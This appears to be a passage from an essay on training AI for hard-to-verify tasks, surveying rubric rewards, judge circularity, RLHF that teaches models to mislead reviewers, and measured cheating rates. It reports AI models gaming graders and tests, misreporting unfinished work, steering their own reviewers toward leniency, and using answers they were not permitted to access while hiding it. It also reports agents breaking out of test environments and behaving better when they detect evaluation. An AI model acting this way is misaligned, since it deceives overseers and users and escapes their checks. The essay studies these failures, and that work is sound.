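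A more serious weakness of the HealthBench results is that GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training reward and graded the test. Physicians wrote the test's criteria, so the criteria were independent of the training judge, but the grading was not. Suppose GPT-4o-mini tends to give credit for a safety warning when the answer only hints at one. Training would then teach the model to hint, and the test would also give the hints credit. When the evaluator resembles the training judge, readers cannot tell from a higher score whether the answers improved or only suited that judge better.

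This circular evaluation affects the comparison between rewards somewhat less than it affects the scores themselves, because the models trained without rubrics also learned from GPT-4o-mini. Even so, a model trained with checklists is presumably better prepared for a test that uses them.

GPQA-Diamond has an answer key, so the 7% gain there is not circular. (GPT-4o identified the model's chosen option only when a program could not.) But a multiple-choice test measures performance on a task that has an exact verifier. Nearly all work on open-ended training has this problem, because a test with exact answers is trustworthy but does not measure the open-ended skill, while a test that does measure it needs someone to judge the results. The best available compromise is to have people who took no part in the training judge the results, on tasks that people can judge well.

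### When a fixed rubric stops helping

In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) did ask people. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, to write short stories, and first showed how training on a fixed rubric goes wrong. The reward rose steadily until it was close to its maximum. But when GPT-5.2, which took no part in the training, compared the trained model's stories with the original model's, the share of comparisons in which it preferred the trained model levelled off at around 55% to 65% within a few hundred steps. The stories also became more repetitive, and a few contained stray words in other languages.

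In another experiment, they trained models for 200 steps on a single criterion, such as plot coherence. Performance on that criterion improved throughout, but overall story quality rose only until about step 100 and then declined. Although the criterion was reasonable, continuing to train on it after the easy improvements had run out made the stories worse. A rubric can thus unintentionally contain exploitable errors of the kind that Egashira and colleagues planted in their arithmetic verifier.

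Motwani and colleagues changed two things. One was the form of the judgement. Instead of giving each story a mark, the judge compares two stories on one criterion and picks the better, and a story's reward is the share of the other stories it beats:

r = (number of stories it beats) / (G − 1)

where G is the number of stories the model wrote for the same prompt. With eight stories, one that beats five of the others earns 5/7. A mark can creep up to its maximum for every story, which leaves training nothing to compare, but a comparison always has a loser.

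The other change was to add the criteria one at a time. Every 100 steps, a new criterion enters with half the total weight, and the older ones share the other half equally. When the fourth arrives, it counts for 1/2 and each of the first three for 1/6. The model's main target therefore changes at about the time it would start to exploit the old one.

The judge was a frozen copy of the original Qwen3-4B. The method used no stronger model, no reference stories and no human ratings, so it is perhaps surprising that the model had anything to learn. The explanation is the generation–verification gap, which Motwani and colleagues define precisely. Let Ḡ be the average quality of a single story by the model. Let V̄(N) be the average quality of the story that the model picks as the best of N of its own. The gap is

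V̄(N) − Ḡ

and if it is above zero, the model recognises better work than it typically produces. They estimated it by having GPT-5.2 compare the chosen stories with single ones. The gap was positive from N = 2 onwards, grew with N, and was larger for a model with 8 billion parameters than for one with 4 billion. Training then tries to make the typical story as good as the chosen one. The catch is that measuring the gap requires a trusted measure of quality. On a task where no such measure exists, nobody can find out in advance whether a model's own judgement is good enough to learn from.

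With both changes, stories were still improving after 1,000 steps, and GPT-5.2 preferred them to the original model's 73.9% of the time. On another writing benchmark, the trained model's win rate across three judge models ranged from 59.2% with Claude 4.5 Opus to 69.3% with GPT-5.2. Three professional annotators also each compared 500 pairs of stories in random order and preferred the trained model's story 70.5% of the time.

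That last figure is good evidence that a reward from a fallible judge can raise quality as people see it, since the annotators were independent of the judge. But people compared the new stories only with the original model's, so the claim that the changing rubric beats the fixed one still rests on AI judgements. Motwani and colleagues also found that comparisons alone, with no schedule of criteria, reached 69.6% on the test where the full method reached 73.9%, so using comparisons apparently mattered more than changing the criteria.

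Stories are also a favourable case because a story that thoughtful readers prefer is close to what people mean by a good story. A research memo, by contrast, can please three professional readers and still be wrong about which projects will succeed.

The same method raised scores on HealthBench by 14.6% over the original model, compared with 8.3% for the fixed rubric. This evidence is weaker because Motwani and colleagues built their 13 training criteria from the benchmark's own rubrics, so training targeted what the benchmark scores. Comparisons also helped much less than they had with stories. Motwani and colleagues suggest this is because medical criteria, such as whether an answer lists a treatment's side effects, are easier to verify, so a judge can score an answer sensibly without comparing it to another.

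### Using exact checks where they exist

Many open-ended tasks have parts that a program can check. No program can evaluate the funding memo as a whole, but one could check whether its budget adds up. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, built a reward on this idea for questions about images. If a criterion requires a particular value, such as the time on a clock face, a judge model copies the value from the answer and a program compares it with the correct one. If a criterion requires judgement, the judge model gives no, half or full credit. About 61% of the criteria in the judge's training data required a particular value.

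Two precautions make the reward harder to exploit. First, the model that copies the value out of a response is not shown the correct value or the image. Otherwise it might copy the correct value, or work out the answer from the image, and credit the response with something it never stated. Second, a response that fails any essential criterion gets no reward, however well it does on the rest, so the answer recommending 780 milliequivalents would earn nothing.

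To test the precautions, Yu and colleagues had their judge score 1,000 deliberately bad responses, including some with no final answer and some targeted attempts to fool it. With the exact checks, the judge wrongly gave credit to 11.5% of the responses with no final answer and 18.0% of the attacks. Without them, the figures were 15.1% and 21.2%. On ordinary responses, the judge was about 95% accurate either way, so measuring a judge's accuracy on ordinary work reveals little about how easily a model in training could exploit it.

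This training raised the model's average score over 15 benchmarks from 73.5 to 78.2. Most of these benchmarks have fixed answers, so the gain isn't just better scores from the rubric, although Yu and colleagues used the same 15 benchmarks to choose the best version of each model. Ordinary RLVR on the same questions reached 77.4, so the rubric accounts for only 0.8 of the 4.7 points gained. On two other sets of training questions, it accounts for 1.3 and 1.7 points. The experiment is therefore better evidence that rubrics can supplement an answer key than that they can replace one.

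Occasionally a rubric works better than the exact check. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026), a study from the investment company Vanguard, gives an example. The researchers trained a small model to rewrite people's questions so that a search engine would find the right documents. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades. The researchers turned these explanations into a rubric with four criteria, such as whether the rewrite keeps the question's meaning, and checked it against expert grades they had set aside. Throughout training, they combined a judge model's rubric scores with an automatic score for the documents found.

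They wanted to avoid the situation where every answer in a group gets the same reward and the model learns nothing. If a model succeeds with probability p and writes G answers, the chance of this under a pass-or-fail reward is

p^G + (1 − p)^G

If a model has a 10% success rate and gives eight answers, there is a 43% chance that all eight fail and a pass-or-fail reward gives no usable signal. The problem was far worse in the experiment, where a pass-or-fail reward gave a usable signal for only 6.5% of questions. Every rewrite failed for about 18% of questions, so for most of the rest every rewrite presumably succeeded. The rubric could still rank those rewrites, and the share of questions with a usable signal rose to about 44%.

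| Training reward | Questions with a usable signal | Searches with the answer in the top three documents |
|---|---|---|
| None (original question) | – | 71.9% |
| Pass or fail | 6.5% | 68.0% |
| Graded search score | 41.4% | 71.9% |
| Graded search score and rubric | 44.6% | 74.0% |

Training on the pass-or-fail reward made the searches worse than using the original questions unchanged, even though that reward was never wrong about whether the documents contained the answer. The graded search score provided plenty of signal but no improvement. Only adding the experts' criteria helped. An exact verifier apparently doesn't always provide the best training signal, because a correct verdict can contain very little information.

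This task has a verifier, despite the paper's title. The questions came from a public dataset with known answers, and both the graded search score and the final test depended on whether the documents contained those answers. That makes the result trustworthy, but it doesn't show how well the method would work when nobody knows the answer.

Training probably needs little human work on other tasks too. Roughly 100 expert grades guided the scoring of more than 600,000 outputs (eight rewrites for each of about 79,000 questions), and Motwani and colleagues used no human grades in training at all. Catalini and colleagues assume in their economic model that human time limits verification but does not limit automation in the same way. These training experiments support only the part about automation, because they do not show that checking finished work has to take more human time than training did.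 Scoring finished memos with a rubric could take as little human time as scoring training attempts, although a director who insists on judging each memo personally would save no time.

### Skills that carry over from checkable tasks

A model might also get better at memos without any training on memos. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued this in a February 2026 interview that Patel published as *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He drew an analogy with the earlier stage of training, in which models learn to predict text. GPT-1, an early language model, learned from a narrow collection of mostly literary text and did not handle other kinds well. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the internet and started doing things nobody had trained it to do, such as continuing the pattern in a list of house sizes and prices, in effect fitting a line to the data.

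Amodei thinks reinforcement learning is repeating this history. It began with mathematics competitions, moved on to programming and is now spreading to many other tasks. On this view, developers build training tasks for variety and expect general ability to follow, rather than trying to cover every skill a model will need. Amodei said that "substantial generalization" from verifiable to unverifiable tasks was already visible.

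Patel objected that if skills carried over, there would be no reason to single out verifiable tasks. Amodei's forecasts do single them out. Amodei gave a 90% chance of AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years, and said the one fundamental uncertainty was about tasks that are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing tool CRISPR, or writing a novel. In Amodei's pessimistic case, AI masters everything verifiable, and many but not all of the skills carry over. So even a prominent supporter of the transfer claim thinks a verification gap might hold capabilities back somewhat. Amodei also has a commercial interest in the matter and offered no measurements of the transfer in this exchange.

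A commentary on the interview, *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, largely agrees but notes that skills work less well outside the area of training. It adds that more is verifiable than people tend to think, if one counts the parts of a task separately. The criteria that Yu and colleagues could check with a program are examples of these parts.

Bowkis and colleagues reply to Amodei directly. Models already write well, even though writing is a fuzzy task. People can judge writing, and developers have trained models on those judgements for years. Bowkis and colleagues think this training, together with training in which models critique their own work, explains the skill better than transfer from mathematics and code. If so, success at writing is no reason to expect success at hard-to-supervise tasks, where training on people's judgements would also teach models people's mistakes.

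The story-writing experiment makes this explanation more plausible. Direct training against a judge produced a large improvement that people confirmed, with no mathematics or code involved. But this shows only that direct training can have this effect. Commercial models are trained both directly and on checkable tasks, so we can't tell from their writing skill which kind of training was responsible. Bowkis and colleagues did not run an experiment to separate the two. One way to do so would be to train a model only on checkable tasks and have independent experts compare its open-ended work before and after.

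Some evidence suggests that transfer is partial at best. Motwani and colleagues, citing Zhang and colleagues, report that the difference between models' performance on checkable and open-ended tasks has grown as developers have done more reinforcement learning on the checkable ones. If skills carried over completely, the difference would not have grown. But it could have grown while open-ended performance also improved, only more slowly, and that would be enough for the rival view to hold.

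Another point from Bowkis and colleagues seems to describe the difficulty better than the argument about writing does. Suppose a developer wants a model that can design experiments to reveal whether another model is honest, but instead trains it to predict the results of existing honesty tests. The two tasks are similar, so the skill may well carry over. But if nobody can tell a good experiment from a bad one, nobody can measure whether it has. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that researchers could either learn enough about how models generalise to predict whether the skill will carry over, or get better at evaluating the experiments themselves.

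A rubric reward requires a person or model with at least a rough idea of what good work looks like, so it tends to fail where neither can judge the work. Transfer from other tasks has no such requirement, which is why so much depends on it. If transfer is strong, a model could become much better at research strategy while the directors reading its memos either noticed no change or couldn't tell whether it was an improvement.

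### METR's results on checkable and open-ended tasks

Kinniment and colleagues provide the most recent comparison of the two kinds of task. Their main measure is the time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled person when a model has a 50% chance of completing it. In November 2026 they reported that time horizons on METR's tasks, most of which involve software, were doubling about every 3.6 months. On a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours. On coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who tried them.

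Models were also improving on hard-to-score tasks, but they still performed much worse on them than on easily scored ones, as the useless evaluations and the poorly scored philosophical arguments show. Newsroom America reported that the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks, and that he said a fuller understanding would take much more work.

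The improvement favours the rival view over a strict symmetry claim. But it could have come from transfer, rubric rewards or more training on text, and the results don't show which. METR's staff could also judge whether an evaluation was useful to them. Scoring the task took a lot of resources, but that is a milder problem than experts themselves being mistaken about a task.

The models in the philosophical-argument task acted as judges, so a developer who used one to reward philosophical writing would be training on judgements that people could improve on. Rubrics might narrow this gap. Gunjal and colleagues found that written criteria helped judges of every size prefer a good medical answer to a spoiled version of it, and helped the smaller judges most. To use rubrics for philosophy, someone would have to write down what makes a philosophical argument good.

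### How much slower training becomes

No study has measured the speed of progress in checkable and open-ended domains on a common scale. METR has a doubling time for its software tasks but not for open-ended ones, so it is impossible to say how much a verification gap slows progress. The experiments do give some idea of how large the disadvantage is in particular cases.

One problem is that a model improves less when its reward isn't based on a trusted answer. In the smaller HealthBench experiment, replacing marks given without a rubric with a rubric based on a reference answer raised the score by 12.0 points. A rubric without a reference answer raised it by 8.1 points, about a third less. This is the most direct estimate available, but it comes from one small model, and GPT-4o-mini did the grading in both training and evaluation.

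Comparing answers in pairs also takes a lot of computing power. Scoring eight programs with a unit test takes eight runs. Comparing every pair of eight stories takes 28 comparisons for each criterion, or 364 for 13 criteria, and a language model has to read two stories for each comparison. Motwani and colleagues acknowledge that the computation grows with the square of the number of answers, and suggest running the comparisons as a tournament to reduce it. The computing power is a considerable expense, but a developer can pay for it, and no person has to read anything.

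In return, the small model closed most of its gap with an 8-billion-parameter model twice its size. Its stories won 12.1% of comparisons with the larger model's before training and 40.0% afterwards. On the Elo scale, which converts win rates into differences in strength, the deficit fell from about 344 points to about 70. GPT-5.2 judged these comparisons, so the exact figures deserve some caution, but the human annotators preferred the trained model, so the gain is probably real.

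All of these numbers come from tasks on which people could recognise good work: physicians had agreed on criteria, readers could say which story they preferred, or the answer was in the document. They suggest that the lack of an exact verifier makes training in such domains less efficient and more expensive but does not stop it. There is no comparable figure for hard-to-supervise tasks. Bansal and colleagues warn that any blind spot in their experts' judgement can pass into the rubric and then into the trained model. If research directors all overrate the same kind of project, a rubric based on their advice will reward memos that recommend such projects, and scores will rise whether or not the memos improve.

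## When outputs come to look better than they are

Suppose a company trains a model to write research memos and rewards every memo that a reviewer approves. At first, out of every 100 memos, 50 are sound, 30 contain a budget error that the reviewer always catches, and 20 rest on a false assumption that the reviewer always misses. The reviewer approves 70. Memos with budget errors earn no reward, so training makes them rarer. But the model earns the same reward whether it replaces them with sound memos or with memos that rest on a false assumption.

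The number of good memos rises to 80 in 100 if the replacements are sound and stays at 50 if they are not. The reviewer approves all 100 in both cases, so the company can't tell from the approval rate whether the replacements are sound.

If approval rises without quality, the memos are no better, and the reviewer, who used to catch 30 of the 50 bad ones, now catches none. The reviewer's J has fallen from 0.6 to 0. The reviewer judges exactly as before, but the memos' faults are now ones the reviewer misses. The same process stopped some of Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic models from improving, though there a faulty program took the place of the reviewer. A convincing memo is usually easier to write than a correct one, so there is some reason to expect approval to rise without quality.

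### Training on human approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues looked for this effect with human reviewers. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They used two tasks with known right answers so they could compare what reviewers approved with what was correct. In one, a 7-billion-parameter model answered a question about a long story by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. In the other, a model of the same size wrote programs to solve algorithmic problems.

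For the story questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one that imitated people's verdicts on this task and one that imitated general preferences between chatbot answers. For the programs, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model. People in a pilot study checked a program by writing two or three simple tests, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem.

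Then 35 experienced readers and 10 students with Python experience judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which was which. They had three minutes for an answer and ten for a program, and earned more for correct verdicts.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Reviewers' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, verdicts on this task | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
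| Story questions, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The share of correct outputs hardly changed in any of the three rows. In the first row, reviewers ended up doing worse than a coin toss. In the second, about half the answers were correct both before and after. When exactly half are correct, J equals 1 minus twice the error rate, so the reviewers' J fell from roughly 0.18 to roughly 0.04.

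The reviewers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. But those programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so the reviewers had to rely on their tests, and wrong programs often passed every test they wrote. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full test suite. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but reviewers could easily find its mistake.

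Wen and colleagues also trained models that were rewarded for actual correctness. Those models improved at the tasks, and their wrong outputs misled people much less often, which suggests that the flawed reward was the cause.

### The errors in the experiment

The study is much weaker evidence than it seemed that ordinary training teaches models to mislead, though it became a standard citation for that claim. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to build on the study's code and noticed that the trained model chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

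They found that the code cut each story off after a few hundred tokens (word fragments), although the stories average about 5,000. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the shortened stories did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model was not given any of the story. Because the model being trained usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't identify it, training could reward little besides persuasive argument.

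Chandna and colleagues then reran the version with general preferences, giving both models the full story. They also switched to a newer model, Llama 3.1, and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original. When they restored the faults but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it did not fall as the reward rose.

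They had only enough computing budget to rerun this version, and did not repeat the human study. The programming result may be more reliable. The code cut off about a third of the programming problems too, and limited the length of the solutions, which might have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code. But most problems were intact, and nobody has shown that the effect disappears without these faults.

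Wen defends the reward model by arguing that real reviewers often cannot read a long source either. That is a fair point about reviewers, but it does not explain why the model being trained should lack the story. The mistake makes the experiment more relevant to the research memo, where the model and its judge are also, in effect, answering questions about a story they have not read. The corrected run resembles cases where the model can find the truth and the judge can see the evidence. In that run, a reward model not built for the task still raised accuracy by 23 points.

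This gives the symmetry claim some support, because a model trained only to persuade does not get better at the task, and its real ability stops growing where its judges fail. But oversight loses more, because reviewers become worse at judging the model's outputs than they were before training began. This process also doesn't stop the model from improving in other ways, such as through practice on checkable tasks.

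### Software that passes its tests

Outputs can also look better than they are because a verifier checks only part of the job. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source software projects and passed the original developers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then read 15 of its submissions and found none good enough to add to the project without changes.

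Four of the 15 had passed every test. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each one. The tasks had taken the original developers 1.3 hours on average. So the model had done a good deal of useful work, but much less than you would assume from the test results.

In a later, larger comparison, METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three well-known projects to review 296 patches (proposed code changes) by five AI models, without telling them where the patches came from. The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches that people had written and the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of those, which shows how much maintainers' verdicts vary, and METR adjusted the models' scores to account for this. After the adjustment, the models' acceptance rate was still 24 percentage points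 below their test-passing rate, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed. Some rejections were about style, but others were because the code didn't fix the problem or broke something else.

It is much less clear whether the gap is growing. The acceptance rate rose more slowly than the test-passing rate, by 9.6 points a year (standard error 5.5). Among only the models that were the best available at their release, the difference was 4.1 points a year (standard error 12.1), which is too imprecise to show whether the gap is growing.

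These results are partly reassuring because the maintainers noticed the faults, which limited the harm to oversight. The models also had only one attempt at each task, whereas a human developer would revise after a reviewer's comments. METR thinks better prompting might fix many of the problems.

The gap between benchmarks and usable work has not closed with models newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most recent in that comparison. In November 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI tried six current models on tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

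### Overselling in everyday use

The maintainers were looking for faults in short patches. On larger projects, people depend more on the model's own account of what it has done. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, writes that models oversell their work, play down problems, and stop early while reporting that they have finished, mostly on tasks that are large or that a program cannot easily check. Greenblatt's impression is that the apparent quality of outputs is improving faster than their actual quality.

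In one case, Greenblatt asked Claude Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a style of code that allows interruptions. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions, but the program kept using the old ones. The existing tests passed because they still tested the old code. In its report, the model described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked directly whether it had converted the program, it said it had not.

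Greenblatt found that having a second copy of the model review the first one's work helps, especially in simple cases. But the first copy's write-up sometimes convinced the reviewer that unfinished work was done. Occasionally this happened even when Greenblatt had told the reviewer to look for the exact kind of cheating that had occurred. Runs that cheated got less done but looked better, so the reviewer's scores could be a surprisingly poor measure of progress. When the first copy launched its own reviewer, it sometimes gave instructions that led to a more lenient review.

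Rubric rewards may have the same problem, because they also depend on a model's judgement. If a write-up can persuade the judge during training, training will reward persuasive write-ups. Greenblatt suspects that poor grading of hard-to-check tasks is the main cause of the pattern, but had no access to the training and could not test this.

This evidence comes largely from one person's experience with two models, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Greenblatt also used them unusually, often leaving them to work alone for long periods on very hard problems, and acknowledges that this probably makes the faults more common. In several examples, it is hard to tell a misleading report from an honest mistake.

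Readers of the post disagreed about what the observations mean. One, an employee of an AI lab, accepted the particular claims but stressed that current models do not work out how training rewards them and then behave accordingly in unfamiliar settings, and that they generally admit mistakes when asked. Greenblatt agreed with much of this but was less sure about the first point, and thought some OpenAI models had probably behaved in roughly that way. Another reader had seen the same faults and said that several times a week Opus 4.6 broke a test and reported that it had already been failing. A third pointed out that employees in large organisations also hide mistakes to look competent, and that such habits may be easier to correct in a model.

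Greenblatt gave a 70% chance that within a year these behaviours would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer among the main obstacles to using the models, and a 45% chance that they would be almost gone. Both estimates are for tasks as difficult for 2027 models as Greenblatt's tasks were for 2026 models. Greenblatt thought similar problems would very likely persist in work that is very difficult to check, where experts often disagree.

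### Following the grader

If the grading of training tasks is to blame, the tendency should grow as training goes on. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) found evidence of such growth in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points of a capabilities training run with no safety training.

A model that optimizes for its grader's approval behaves the same as one that pursues its developers' intent, as long as the grader rewards the right behavior. To tell them apart, the researchers changed the model's beliefs about the grader.

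1. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and memos, describing a world in which the grader rewards one behaviour and the company's leadership prefers the opposite.
2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents, and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared how often each showed the behaviour.

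The method includes a second party because a model that learns only what the grader likes might assume that everyone else likes it too. Putting the preference in training documents rather than the prompt makes the model less likely to recognise a test. As a check, Højmark and colleagues applied the method to models they had deliberately trained to please a grader, users or the leadership, and it identified the right party each time.

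One task forced the model to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish the job. The late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Højmark and colleagues usually measure such gaps in log-odds, because percentages are squeezed together near 0 and 100. With r₁ and r₂ as the two rates, the gap is

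ln(r₁/(1 − r₁)) − ln(r₂/(1 − r₂))

which comes to about 0.7 for the early version and 4.2 for the late one.

The late version already broke its promise in most cases before it saw any documents. Believing that the grader rewards finishing changed its behavior little, but believing that the grader rewards honesty made it keep its promise. This strong response to a good grader is somewhat encouraging, but it also means that the model's honesty depended on what it believed the grader rewards.

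The trend was similar for harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the late versions followed the grader more than the early ones, although the strength of the trend varied. When the documents described a conflict between users and the leadership and left out the grader, behaviour changed comparatively little over the run. In a separate comparison, training an open model to cheat on tests raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

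These versions of o3 had no safety training, so the rates do not describe any product. Højmark and colleagues also limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. But the result suggests a worse problem than the controlled experiments with faulty verifiers did. In those experiments, a model had to find a verifier's weakness by chance and learn it through repetition. A model that has learned to infer its grader's preferences might adapt to a new reviewer immediately. This is speculation, because the study measured only whether the model follows the grader's preferences, not whether it can find a reviewer's blind spots.

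Anthropic's tests have shown hints of this. In one case that Højmark and colleagues describe, a Claude Mythos model gained access to the correct answers without permission, then submitted a deliberately imperfect solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

### How often current models cheat

Tasks with no honest solution are useful for counting this kind of behaviour, because any apparent success must be false. Anthropic has tested its models on such tasks both with and without an instruction not to cheat. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the results, gives these rates of cheating:

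| Model | Coding | Coding, told not to cheat | Computer use | Computer use, told not to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% | 24.0% | 31.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% | 13.3% | 3.8% |

The newer model cheated less and responded much more strongly to the instruction. But it still cheated on one in five impossible problems after a clear warning, so a customer cannot simply accept its reports.

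Later models do much better on some tests. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 25 scenarios in which an agent could take a shortcut. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one in which an agent had to free up storage space and deleted a large file that another team was using. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, a news site, 2026) adds that Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1% of runs, and Grok 4.7 in 50.9%. Not all of these scenarios were impossible tasks, so the figures are not comparable with Anthropic's.

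In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice reports that the two Claude models differed on another benchmark, which is still under development. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%. The rate evidently depends heavily on the scenarios. It also depends on whether the task appears to be a test. In one environment, Fable 5.2 took the shortcut 34% of the time, but only 7% when the prompt began with a line describing the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line lowered the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

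If models behave better when they recognise a test, low cheating rates in tests make them look better behaved than they are. Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, makes this possibility hard to dismiss. In 43% of the transcripts from its automated behaviour audit, a judge found internal signs that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this affected a substantive choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives little idea of how much the model's behaviour changes as a result, or in which direction.

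Most models still do this on very hard problems. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave frontier models new programming problems after removing every route to the answer from the environment. Nearly all of them looked for the answer anyway. They searched the project's history for the official fix, then the version-control system's data files, and then the rest of the disk for a newer copy of the code or the hidden tests. These attempts were concentrated on the hardest problems, so a benchmark of mostly easier problems would show a low average rate of attempts.

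### Which faults developers have reason to fix

Commercial pressure gives some reason for hope. A developer wastes expensive training when its model learns to exploit a faulty test, and a customer who discovers that a "finished" conversion never happened may move to a competitor. Carlsmith finds some comfort in this pressure, and it seems to be working, at least on the more blatant faults. Højmark and colleagues note that METR's highest detected cheating rate for any public model was for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Later in 2026, an OpenAI model had the lowest rate in Gray Swan's ranking. The tests were different, but that probably doesn't fully explain such a large change.

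However, the pressure depends on somebody finding out. Customers notice a deleted file or a crashing program within hours, and they complain. Some cheating is also public and embarrassing. In July 2026, according to InternetUA, a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. Developers have good reason to stop visible failures like these, and they can measure whether they have.

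Other faults emerge only after months, such as when a forecast in the research memo turns out wrong or a product sells badly. One reader of Greenblatt's post suggested that companies ask users weeks later how the advice worked out and train on the replies. That could help with forecasts, which eventually turn out right or wrong. It would help less with a whole research strategy, because the director will struggle to tell whether the memo, the staff or bad luck caused a failure.

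If the fault never comes to light, nobody complains and the company has no commercial reason to remove it. Commercial pressure may even favor faulty work. Customer satisfaction is also a verifier, and it produces false positives when customers are satisfied with work that is wrong. A company that tries two versions of a model and releases the one customers prefer will tend to release the more convincing one for work that customers can't judge. The whole market is then in the same position as the memo reviewer.

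Greenblatt likewise expects the faults that are easy to notice and measure to improve fairly quickly, but doubts that commercial incentives alone will fix the rest. That doubt would be wrong if overselling were a single habit, because developers could then train it away on tasks they can check and it would also disappear from tasks they can't.

The limited evidence points the other way. Although Fable 5.2 took blatant shortcuts much less often than Opus 5.5, peralice found that it overclaimed and exploited weak graders about as much. In some runs the grader marked the model's work as cheating, but the model's explanations were so plausible that peralice at first thought the grader had a bug. A closer look showed that the numbers in the code differed from those the model had reported.

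## Checking finished work: accuracy in each case, and human time

Training can use a verifier that is often wrong, because training draws on many verdicts and random mistakes tend to cancel out. A director deciding whether to fund the projects in one memo has only the verdict on that memo, and correct verdicts on other memos don't help if that one is wrong.

### What an approval is worth

Verifiers A and B from the training calculations both accept 90% of good work, but A accepts 10% of bad work and B accepts 50%. Late in training, using B instead of A only doubled the number of steps. If each verifier checks 100 finished memos, half of them good, A approves 45 good memos and 5 bad ones, so 10% of the memos it approves are bad. B also approves 45 good memos but lets through 25 bad ones, so 36% of the memos it approves are bad. These percentages are calculated from assumed error rates, and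 no study has measured them.

In general,

(bad ÷ good, after approval) = (bad ÷ good, before checking) × (share of bad work accepted ÷ share of good work accepted)

The last factor, the ratio of the two acceptance rates, is 1/9 for A and 5/9 for B. J, which sets the direction of training, is the difference between those rates, so verifiers with the same J can have different ratios. A very strict verifier that accepted 41% of good memos and 1% of bad ones would have the same J as B, 0.4, but only about 2% of the memos it approved would be bad. It would also reject most of the good memos, which may not matter much if a system can write another one for a few dollars. So a verifier that is mediocre for training can still give approvals that people can rely on, as long as nearly all its mistakes are false negatives.

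The company could also have B check each memo several times and keep only the memos that pass every check. If B's errors were independent across checks, only 9% of the memos approved after four checks would be bad, slightly better than after one check by A, but 34% of the good memos would be rejected. In that case more checking would make up for B's errors, much as more steps did in training.

But a verifier that misjudges a memo once will probably misjudge it again for the same reason. Using several different verifiers may also help less than expected. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judge models were worth only about two independent votes, because they tended to make the same mistakes. A mistake that B would repeat on one memo does less harm in training, because such mistakes average out over thousands of memos, provided the model can't learn what causes them.

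### How training changes the calculation

The calculation so far assumes that the quality of the work is fixed. Training changes that quality, and how this affects oversight depends on which kind of error the verifier makes.

| Verifier and work | Memos approved, out of 100 | Bad share of approved memos |
|---|---|---|
| A, half the memos good | 50 | 10% |
| B, half the memos good | 70 | 36% |
| B, 95% of the memos good | 88 | 3% |
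| B, half the memos good, and B accepts every bad one | 95 | 53% |

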